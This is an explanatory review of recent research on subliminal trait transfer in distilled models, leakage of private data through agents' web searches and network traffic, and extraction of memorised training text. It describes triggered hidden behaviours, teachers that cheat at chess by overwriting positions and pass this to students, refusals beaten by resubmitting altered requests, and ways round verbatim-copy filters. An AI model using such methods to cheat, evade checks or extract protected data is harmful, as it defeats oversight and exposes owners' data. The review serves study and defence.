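A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever Δ changed the teacher's output on that input. If Δ was a training step that made the teacher more likely to name owls, a student step that overlaps positively with Δ makes the student more likely to name them too.

The same thing happens in networks far simpler than a language model. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher network learns to recognize handwritten digits. The teacher also has spare outputs that are not trained. A student network learns to copy only these spare outputs, and only on random noise, yet it acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits.

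The theorem covers only a step taken at the shared starting point, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee the same alignment later in training. The theorem also assumes that training changed the teacher's parameters. The owl experiment changed only the teacher's instructions, so the theorem suggests why the trait might transfer but does not strictly apply.

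Starting from the same parameters matters because J depends on them. In a different model, training on the same numbers changes different parameters, in directions that may be unrelated to owls. The Decoder reports that lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not those built on Qwen2.5.

This barrier is not absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number lists, mostly with Pythia, a family of small research models. They counted how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student did:

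| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The initial parameters here are the random values a model has before any training. Traits transferred in every condition, but the effect was usually tiny between different models. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

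Ordinary text can transfer more of a trait between unrelated models than lists of numbers can. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used one small model to score 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers. They kept the 25,000 pairs that best fitted an instruction either to flatter the user or to be evil. Training on these pairs strengthened the corresponding trait in four unrelated models as well.

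### What the numbers carry

According to The Decoder, AI classifiers failed to detect the trait reliably in the lists, and the statistical traces get past both human and algorithmic filters. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a teacher's lists from control lists. It scored 0.53, meaning that, given one list of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's 53% of the time.

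They concluded that the two kinds of list are not meaningfully separable, but that holds only for single lists. If the 53% reflects a real difference and the lists are independent, comparing the average scores of about 480 lists from each source would identify the teacher's lists 95% of the time, and the student trains on 10,000 lists.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, found a pattern by pooling lists in this way, which they attribute to token entanglement. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but only thousands of internal dimensions to represent them, so raising the probability of one token also raises that of some unrelated ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, "owl" is entangled with "087". A teacher told to love owls therefore writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" more often becomes more likely to say "owl".

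Zur and colleagues tested the link directly by telling the model that it loved a certain number. Telling it that it loved 23 raised the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. They also counted entangled numbers in the teachers' datasets. For most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's dataset than in the others, so the researchers could often tell from the counts which animal the teacher had been told to love. The method failed for some animals, such as the elephant, for which subliminal learning was also weak.

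Entanglement is only part of the explanation. When Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, transfer of the owl preference in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the trait still passed after researchers excluded entangled tokens from the training data.

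Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activations. An instruction to love cats has much the same effect on the teacher as adding such a vector. When they removed the vector while the teacher was writing its lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Removing the matching vector from a trained student eliminated more than half the effect. Some preferences, including those for raccoons and frogs, did not respond to steering, and these did not transfer.

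It is also unclear whether the signal lies in how often each number appears or in their order. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random draw that matched only the teacher's number frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Counting how often each number appears would therefore detect much of the signal in some models but miss most of it in others.

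Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, gave a teacher a known steering vector and measured how closely the student's vector matched it. A few hundred lists were enough for an almost exact match when the student had the teacher's full probabilities for each token, but when it had only the tokens the teacher wrote, it fell well short even with tens of thousands of lists. The few hundred lists already contained enough positions to identify the vector, and the extra lists served mainly to average out the randomness in the teacher's choice of tokens.

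### How much depends on the training method

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed that the effect first grows and then shrinks as the rank increases. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Neither passed when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

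The effect also depended on the instructions in the context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal under that instruction, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default instruction. A developer who tested the student only under the default instruction would miss the transferred trait.

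However, the title of Blank and colleagues' paper goes too far. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a small Pythia model while training all of its parameters. Blank and colleagues did not obtain it when they trained three larger models this way, so full training may weaken the effect in models of that size, but it does not prevent it in every model.

Models also differ in how readily they pick up traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal. In Hu and colleagues' study, two Llama models learned almost nothing under the usual method, but picked up the trait when the researchers trained only the table that converts tokens into the model's internal representation. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a dataset carries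 no trait.

### Whether private aims could spread

A model might also pass hidden aims to its successors, which would be more worrying than passing on a simple trait such as a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) considered this possibility in *Beyond Owls*, including the case of models that secretly serve a particular person or government. Such aims are hard to produce and measure reliably, so the researchers tested simpler substitutes.

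In one experiment, a teacher model learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before fine-tuning and at most 7.3% for control students. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step, which carry much more information than the written numbers.

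These results show that a rule for when to misbehave, or a tendency to cheat, can pass through data that never mentions it. The researchers deliberately gave every teacher its trait, so the results do not show that a model's own private aims leak. The standard owl instruction even tells the teacher to let its love of owls influence its answers.

In all of this evidence, the trait passes to the student as a by-product of imitation, not because the teacher sends it on purpose. Blank and colleagues found that students also learn random steering vectors, which have no meaning for a teacher to convey.

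The realistic danger is that a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an earlier one with the same base model and passes on an unnoticed flaw. The evidence gives much less reason to expect aims to spread among unrelated models, because number lists transfer few traits between models with different bases. The receiving model must also be trained on the outputs, since reading them in a conversation does not change its parameters.

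### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Testing a student model for a love of owls is easy if the tester already suspects that trait. Two methods from 2026 look for a hidden trait without a prior guess about what it is, and both operate on whole datasets.

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, relies on the fact that the teacher's lists are, on average, most probable under the instruction it actually had. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same principle to search for a PIN, but possible instructions, unlike PINs, can't all be listed. SALVE therefore first finds a set of internal vectors that makes the lists as probable as possible. It then has the model put these vectors into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the lists.

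In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered instruction named the right animal. One instruction described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". SALVE also worked on datasets from which students had learned nothing, so it can reveal a trait that a test of the student would miss. When Hu and colleagues ran it on randomly chosen pairs of answers, it almost always returned a generic instruction, which suggests false alarms are rare.

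Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, compares the effects of several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of ten tasks, such as continuing number sequences or summarizing news. Each task changes the parameters in its own way, but the trait should change them in much the same way every time. The method estimates the direction of that shared change as

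û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions on which the datasets disagree.

Removing this direction from a student eliminated the animal preference without harming the student's performance on any task tested. A large change along the same direction made the model mention the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so an investigator can use this method to identify the trait.

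STIFLE always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists, so someone has to check what that direction does. Egan and colleagues tested the method only on animal preferences in one model. They argue that a trait too inconsistent for STIFLE to find is mostly harmless, because student models would not inherit it reliably. This argument is less reassuring for a trait like the switch to French, which stays hidden until a trigger appears, and they have not yet tested the method on such traits.

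## Private documents and plans inferred from an AI agent's web searches

A research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and searches again. If it can also read a company's private files, their contents influence what it searches for next. After reading an internal sales report, for example, it may include the report's numbers in a search for outside figures to compare them with. The files stay inside the company, but the queries go to a search provider, and perhaps also through a proxy server, a logging service or a browser extension.

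*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an observer can learn from an AI agent's web search queries alone. The name refers to the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information reveal more together than they do separately. Because the queries are in plain language, the observer doesn't need a copy of the agent's model or a specially trained decoder.

### How three harmless queries reveal a figure

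One of the companies in the test is a grocer called Lee's Market, whose online traffic grew by 15% in 2020, according to its internal documents. The agent first searches the web twice for information about that growth. These queries reveal the topic but contain no figure. The agent then finds the figure in a private document and moves on to a new question that depends on it, so its third query contains "15%". An observer who reads the three queries in order can guess that 15% is the growth figure the agent was looking for earlier.

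Here an observer can learn more from the queries together than the sum of what each reveals alone, which was impossible in the 50/51% example. The first two queries reveal nothing about the size of the growth. The third reveals almost nothing about it, because a reader who sees only that query can't tell what the 15% refers to. Together, the three queries reveal the figure.

### How often agents leak

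MosaicLeaks contains 1,001 tasks, each a chain of two to seven questions in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Most chains mix private documents with public web pages. For instance, the question about Lee's Market might be followed by one about which year Instagram's content share was 15%.

A language model plays the observer. It sees the agent's web queries in time order, but not the private files, the searches within them, the agent's reasoning or its final answers. Gurung and colleagues measure three levels of leakage:

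- **Intent:** the observer works out which questions the agent is researching.
- **Answers:** the observer receives questions about the private documents and answers at least one correctly.
- **Full information:** the observer states a true private fact without receiving any questions.

Their main measure, used in the table below, is the share of tasks in which the observer gets at least one private answer or claim fully or partly right. Guessing the intent does not count. A task counts as solved only if the agent answers every question in the chain correctly.

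| Model | Solved | Solved, with privacy instruction | Leaked | Leaked, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 44.5% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 50.1% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 51.6% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 34.8% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 25.6% | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 60.8% | 9.7% | 1.9% |

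For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the observer identified the research intent in 51.1% of tasks, fully answered a private question in 18.7%, and stated a private fact unprompted in 11.7%. Gemma4-31B-IT solved the most tasks and leaked the least, so solving more tasks does not require leaking more.

These rates are high partly because of how the researchers selected questions. For each question that led to a new document, they had a model write two or three trial searches, and they discarded the question if none contained the linking detail. The rates are useful for comparing agents, but they don't measure how often an agent would leak in ordinary office work.

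The privacy instruction warned the agent that outsiders might see its web searches and asked it not to reveal company information. It removed most of Gemma's leakage but had no effect on StepFun's. Where it helped, it seems to have worked mainly by reducing the number of searches rather than changing their wording. With the instruction, Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 3.2 web queries per task, down from 3.8, and solved fewer tasks.

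Training an agent only to succeed at its tasks made the leak worse. Gurung and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded Qwen3-4B-Instruct for finding and selecting the documents that contained the answers. The share of tasks it solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained agent sent about twice as many web queries, which gave the observer more information to draw inferences from. Leakage also rose in two other models, including Gemma-3-4B-IT, where it went from 0.7% to 18.8%. Before training, however, Gemma had rarely searched the web and had solved only 7.4% of tasks.

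Some of this leakage comes from single queries. In a task about a fictional healthcare company, the agent trained only for success searched for "MediConn Solutions cloud migration 70% completion milestone Q1 2025 month official announcement", which reveals a private fact on its own. The main measure counts such cases together with leaks that appear only when queries are combined, so it doesn't show how many leaks someone checking queries one at a time would have missed.

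### Training an agent to search discreetly

Gurung and colleagues' remedy is Privacy-Aware Deep Research (PA-DR), which keeps the rewards for success and adds a penalty for leaking. Running a large model as the observer at every training step would take too much compute, so the researchers trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a list of queries leaks something private. On lists not used in its training, the classifier detected 76.3% of the leaks, and 62.5% of its alarms were correct.

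The agent sends its web queries in batches, one batch each time it plans its next step. For every batch w, the method calculates two costs:

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

Here W contains the new batch and the earlier batches for the current question and the previous one. The direct cost penalizes a batch that leaks by itself, and the mosaic cost penalizes one that makes the earlier queries more revealing. The larger of the two costs reduces the agent's reward.

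Suppose the classifier gives a new batch a leak probability of 0.2 and the earlier batches 0.3, but gives all of them together 0.9. The direct cost is zero because the new batch looks harmless on its own. The mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and it is assigned to the new batch because that batch completed the leak. If the earlier batches had already reached 0.9, the new batch's mosaic cost would also be zero.

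Neither penalty can exceed 0.5. Retrieving the right document adds 1.25 to the score, while searching in the right place without finding it adds 0.25. A revealing search that finds the document therefore scores higher than a discreet one that doesn't, but a discreet search that finds it scores highest.

After this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 58.1% of tasks, up from 48.7%, and leakage fell from 34.0% to 6.5%. The gain in accuracy comes from the rewards for success, since training on those alone raised accuracy to 59.3%. Adding the privacy penalty lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

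The agent achieved this by wording its web queries differently, while sending more of them than before training (5.1 per task). The share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. In the task about MediConn's move to the cloud, for example, it searched for "healthcare technology cloud migration trends 2024-2025".

To check whether both penalties mattered, the researchers trained the agent with each one alone. Leakage was 15.1% when they penalized only batches that leaked by themselves, and 14.5% when they penalized only leaks that arose from combining batches. Using both penalties more than halved these rates, with about the same success. This is fairly good evidence that judging batches separately is not enough, although each figure comes from a single training run. The penalty on individual batches also covers some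 combinations of queries, because one batch can contain several.

A simple filter gave much of the same protection without any training. It deleted the company's name from each web query, along with other names and specific details that the agent had already seen in the private files. Leakage from the untrained agent fell from 34.0% to 11.6%, with no change in the agent's success. The filter handles each query separately, but it reduces the combined leak because it removes the details that link one query to another. Combining the filter with PA-DR reduced leakage to 2.0%.

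### Who judges the leak, and what the observer sees

StepFun-3.5-Flash had several roles in this study. It wrote the list of private facts, labelled the classifier's training data, and served as both observer and judge in the main evaluation. The agent could therefore have learned to hide information from StepFun in particular. To test this, Gurung and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 100 tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 as observer and judge:

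| Agent (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) | Leaked, according to StepFun | Leaked, according to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.3% | 52.0% |
| Trained for success only | 49.7% | 75.7% |
| PA-DR | 7.3% | 14.3% |

Privacy training still reduces leakage with Opus, but the remaining leakage is about twice as high as with StepFun. The gap is much larger for research intent, which StepFun identified in 19.0% of tasks after PA-DR and Opus in 75.7%. The training therefore protects facts and figures much better than what a company is investigating, which may be the more valuable secret if the company is planning an acquisition or a new product. The researchers did not check whether people would agree with the models' judgements about what had leaked.

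The observer sees every web query from one task, in order, with no other queries mixed in. Gurung and colleagues call this a stress test because a real observer might see only some of the queries, or a mixture from many users. But a search provider could collect a customer's queries over months, which the study did not test.

A provider may also know which company is paying for the searches, even if no query names it. The answer-level test comes closest to this situation because many of its questions name the company. On that test, PA-DR reduced leakage from 18.7% to 3.5%, so its benefit doesn't depend entirely on hiding the name.

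All the private documents belong to three invented companies. The researchers tested the trained agents on a company left out of training, so the agents could not have memorized which names to avoid. If the company were real, an observer could also compare the queries with news reports and financial filings.

Commercial agents have safeguards against sending out private data, but a leak in small pieces can get past a rule that applies to one action at a time. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describes a ChatGPT flaw that let mailbox data leak one character at a time despite a rule on individual links. The security firm Radware disclosed the flaw in January 2026, and OpenAI has fixed it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check that looks for information from a conversation about to be sent to a third party, then blocks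 it or asks the user. The check also covers searches by ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The Lee's Market queries would be a hard case for such a check, because the only private detail in them is a common number.

### What the visited sites reveal

An internet provider or a company firewall usually can't read encrypted queries, but it can often see which sites a computer contacts. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that run on a user's own machine. These agents visited about 70 to 140 domains per request, which makes their activity easy to distinguish from a person's browsing.

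The observer first runs an agent on their own requests and records the sites it visits. They then show a language model five of these examples and a new list of sites, and ask it to reconstruct the request behind the new list. On 20 test requests, the reconstructions scored 0.77 out of 1 for having the same purpose as the original and 0.74 for needing the same kind of source, but only 0.52 for matching the specific subject.

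Jeong and colleagues summarize this as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the requests. The scores are GPT-4's ratings of similarity, not the share of requests recovered, and even reconstructions based on 2% of the sites scored 0.35 for purpose. The observer usually learns what kind of task the user has and roughly what it concerns, but often not the exact question.

Much of the information in the list of sites is redundant. The score for purpose stayed at 0.77 with only 40% of the domains visible, and fell to 0.61 with 10%. Limiting an agent to 10% of the domains barely changed a model's rating of its report, so agents could reveal less by visiting fewer sites.

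An observer learns more by watching the same user for longer. Jeong and colleagues created fictional people with 32 traits each, such as employment status and religion, and wrote requests that reflected five of these traits. After three sessions, the observer's guesses were close to the truth on 6 to 10 traits for most people. After seven sessions, they were typically close on 12 to 14 traits, and on 19 in the best case. This attack uses no text that the model writes, unlike the attack that infers stored memories from an assistant's emails.

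Some of the trait scores are less impressive than they look. The observer scored 0.90 on whether someone was a military veteran, but in most populations, always guessing "no" would also score well. The increase in scores from three sessions to seven is better evidence that the observer learned about people from the searches, because always guessing the most common answer would not become more accurate with more sessions.

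Sending decoy requests can hide some of the signal. Adding one decoy to each real request lowered the score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61, and adding five lowered it to 0.57. Each decoy requires another full round of searches. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the sites from the internet provider, but the VPN operator can still see them.

### Packet sizes and timing

When a chatbot runs on a provider's servers, someone watching the user's connection sees only encrypted traffic to that provider. Most chatbots send their answers piece by piece as they generate them, and encryption hides the text of each piece but not its approximate length or arrival time.

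McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether packet sizes and timings reveal the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet data and tested them on wordings left out of training. On a measure where guessing would score about 50%, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models and 71% for the most resistant one.

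Conversations about a given sensitive topic are rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected how well a classifier would find one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that it could catch 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The test was too small to establish this. If the true false positive rate were 1 in 4,000, a sample of 11,716 unrelated questions would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce 2.5 false alarms for every 0.2 correct detections, so more than 90% of the flagged conversations would be innocent. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively.

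Even a classifier with that error rate could identify people who return to a topic. A flag would be 800 times more likely for a target conversation (20%) than for an unrelated one (0.025%). Suppose one user in 10,000 regularly asks about the topic. One flag raises the odds that a given user is that person from 1:10,000 to about 1:12, and a second raises them to 64:1 if false alarms are independent. McDonald and Bar Or expect that observing the same user repeatedly would help an attacker, but they did not test this.

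Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* summarizes a study in which an observer used traffic patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. The study tested four versions of speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead. When the model's answers varied little, the observer was right over 75% of the time for all four versions. When the answers were more random, accuracy ranged from 24% to nearly 100%. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

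McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Classifier score before | Classifier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. Adding fake packets doesn't slow the answer, but it doubles or triples the traffic. Adding random text hides the length of each piece but not its arrival time.

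The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to act or did not reply. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), its own account of the work, Microsoft judged that the added random text reduced the attack on its Azure service to a level that is no longer a practical risk. When the research became public in November, iTnews reported in *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* that there was no indication anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

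## Memorised training text drawn out by repeated sampling

Keeping a secret out of a model's context does not remove what the model learned in training. Language models memorize part of their training text, meaning their parameters store it well enough for the model to reproduce it word for word or nearly so. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which happens only when the text appears in an output.

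The usual test for memorization uses 100 tokens known to be in the training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 when it always picks the most probable next token. The result is yes or no. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "no" can be misleading. In one example, Pythia 12B reproduced the training text for 36 tokens but ranked the correct next token second, so it picked a different one and did not return to the training text.

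Chatbots usually pick tokens at random, so they sometimes pick the second most likely token instead of the most likely one. If Pythia samples from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, it has a 16.2% chance of writing all 50 tokens correctly.

Most memorised passages are unlikely to appear in any one sample, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 87%, the whole passage appears in about one sample in 1,000.

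### How many samples it takes

Suppose a model writes a certain passage with probability q each time someone samples from it. The chance that n independent samples all miss the passage is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p. For a passage with q = 0.001, the formula gives:

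| Samples | Chance that the passage appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 4,600 | 99% |

An observer needed 2.7 million outputs to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in how often a common feature appears. For memorised text, 3,000 are enough, because a single appearance shows that the model memorised the passage, provided the passage is so long that a model would almost never write it otherwise.

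Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can skip the sampling. They run the model once over the passage, multiply the token probabilities to get q, and apply the formula. Hayes and colleagues did this for 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data. The yes-or-no test found 1.3% of the passages in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

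The yes-or-no test can exaggerate the risk when someone samples only a few times. The smaller model needed more than 17 samples per passage before 1.3% of the passages had an even chance of appearing.

With enough samples, a model might also write a passage by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues applied the same measure to emails that were not in the training data. After 500,000 samples, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Most of the Enron matches therefore reflect memorisation.

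The measure assumes that the attacker already has the text just before the passage and can recognize a success. A phone number or credit card number is easy to recognize because the attacker can check it elsewhere. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an operator could limit each user's queries, but n includes the samples of everyone who shares results, so a limit on each account does not necessarily keep n low.

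### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 team prompted GPT-2 with short strings from the web and searched Google by hand for what it wrote. The confirmed passages made up about 0.00001% of its training data.

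Nasr and colleagues automated the checking. They compared outputs with nine terabytes of public web text and counted any copied stretch of at least 50 tokens. To set that threshold, they looked for accidental overlaps in news articles written after the datasets were complete, found none longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled that length. In a billion tokens from GPT-2, they found 165,628 distinct copied sequences of 50 tokens. This number is not directly comparable with the 600 passages, because one long passage contains many such sequences. Still, they concluded that earlier attacks had drawn out much more training text than anyone had been able to verify.

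With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of the tokens ChatGPT wrote belonged to a copied stretch, compared with 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model with less training as a chat assistant. The researchers then found a type of prompt that pushed ChatGPT out of its usual conversational behaviour, so that it sometimes wrote raw web text and copied about 150 times as often. For $200 in queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also found memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, in 16.9% of the outputs they tested.

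ChatGPT produced more than 93% of these strings only once. The Good-Turing method uses the share of observations seen exactly once so far to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. By this estimate, roughly four in five further memorized strings would have been new, so the strings obtained for $200 were only a small part of those available. Nasr and colleagues calculated a lower limit of 1.5 million distinct memorized 50-token sequences. They thought the true number was probably in the hundreds of millions, but this assumes that ChatGPT behaves like a much smaller open model when sampled further.

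The standard test would have missed nearly all of this. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest memorised strings it had already output, it completed only 3.5% exactly. The related model with less chat training completed 75%. Chat training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

Nasr and colleagues reported the flaw to OpenAI in August 2023, worked with the company to mitigate it, and waited 90 days before publishing. Blocking one kind of prompt did not solve the underlying problem. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's chat training and recover thousands of training examples. Co-author Cooper explains that one approach was to train ChatGPT further through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, after which it reproduced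 pieces of *New York Times* articles.

### Whole books from four commercial models

Extraction can also recover much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the probabilistic measure to books and extracts nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had full control over how the model chose its tokens, which customers of commercial models lack.

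Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether the same was possible with four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening phrase from a book, asked it to continue, and then repeatedly asked for more without supplying any more of the book's text. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order.

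The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Attempts to get past refusals | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

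Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers submitted randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. The formula for repeated sampling applies to refusals too. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these runs suggest that chance was about 0.4% for Claude and 0.02% for GPT-4.1. A safeguard that blocks 99.6% of attempts will probably fail within a few hundred.

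Once Claude had started, it continued through 480 requests, each of which yielded an average of about 150 words of the book. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Its low score reflects that refusal more than a lack of memorised text, because it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier, and the researchers extracted more when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals.

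The researchers also tuned settings such as response length separately for each model. For these reasons, they warn against using the results to rank the models by how much they memorize or how well they resist extraction.

*Harry Potter* is also an unusually favourable case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book, although Claude reproduced over 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none could continue its opening phrase.

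Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day waiting period ended in December.

### When pooled matches stop being evidence

A more recent study reports wider extraction but has weaker controls. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from other books, took 100 samples per excerpt, and pooled every match with the original text. By this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

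Cooper objects that the measure counts any match of five or more consecutive words, anywhere in the book. A book with 300 excerpts produces 30,000 outputs. If a common five-word phrase turns up by chance in one output in 10,000, the phrase has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in those 30,000. Repeated sampling therefore increases false matches as well as real ones. The summaries also supply names, events and distinctive words, from which a capable model could rebuild short phrases it never memorised.

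Cooper says the missing control is to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended. Liu and colleagues compared the test books with unrelated books and with the outputs for those books, and found far fewer matches. But this comparison can't show how much a summary of the right book contributes.

Liu and colleagues' breakdown of the matches by length helps separate the stronger evidence from the weaker. In tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, 76.6% of the matched words were in stretches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in stretches of 50 or more. The longer stretches cover roughly 3% of an average book, but much more of a few popular books, including 68.9% of *Coraline* with GPT-4o. Cooper, who also co-wrote the studies by Hayes, Nasr and Ahmed, accepts that the longest passages are genuine extraction.

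The attack is also expensive. Cooper estimates that sampling from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. Putting the fragments in order would also require a copy of the book.

### Filters that block exact copies

Some companies compare a model's output with a collection of protected texts and block matches. This per-output inspection can work well for exact copies, but a small change breaks the match. If a filter blocks any run of 50 matching words, an output that changes one word in every 40 would pass, even though it reproduces 97.5% of the text. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues warned in the title of a 2022 paper that preventing verbatim memorization gives "a false sense of privacy".

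The texts that Ahmed and colleagues extracted contain such changes. In a passage from *The Catcher in the Rye*, for example, Grok wrote "kick" where the original has "bang". Short answers also helped the researchers avoid the filters, because each contained less of the book. A monitor that joined the answers from one conversation would have had thousands of words to compare instead of a few hundred.

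Blocking an output can reveal which text it matched. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with a notice that it had stopped because of "recitation". The notice named the book and gave the start and end positions of the match. The books included *Sapiens*, *Twilight* and *The Kite Runner*.

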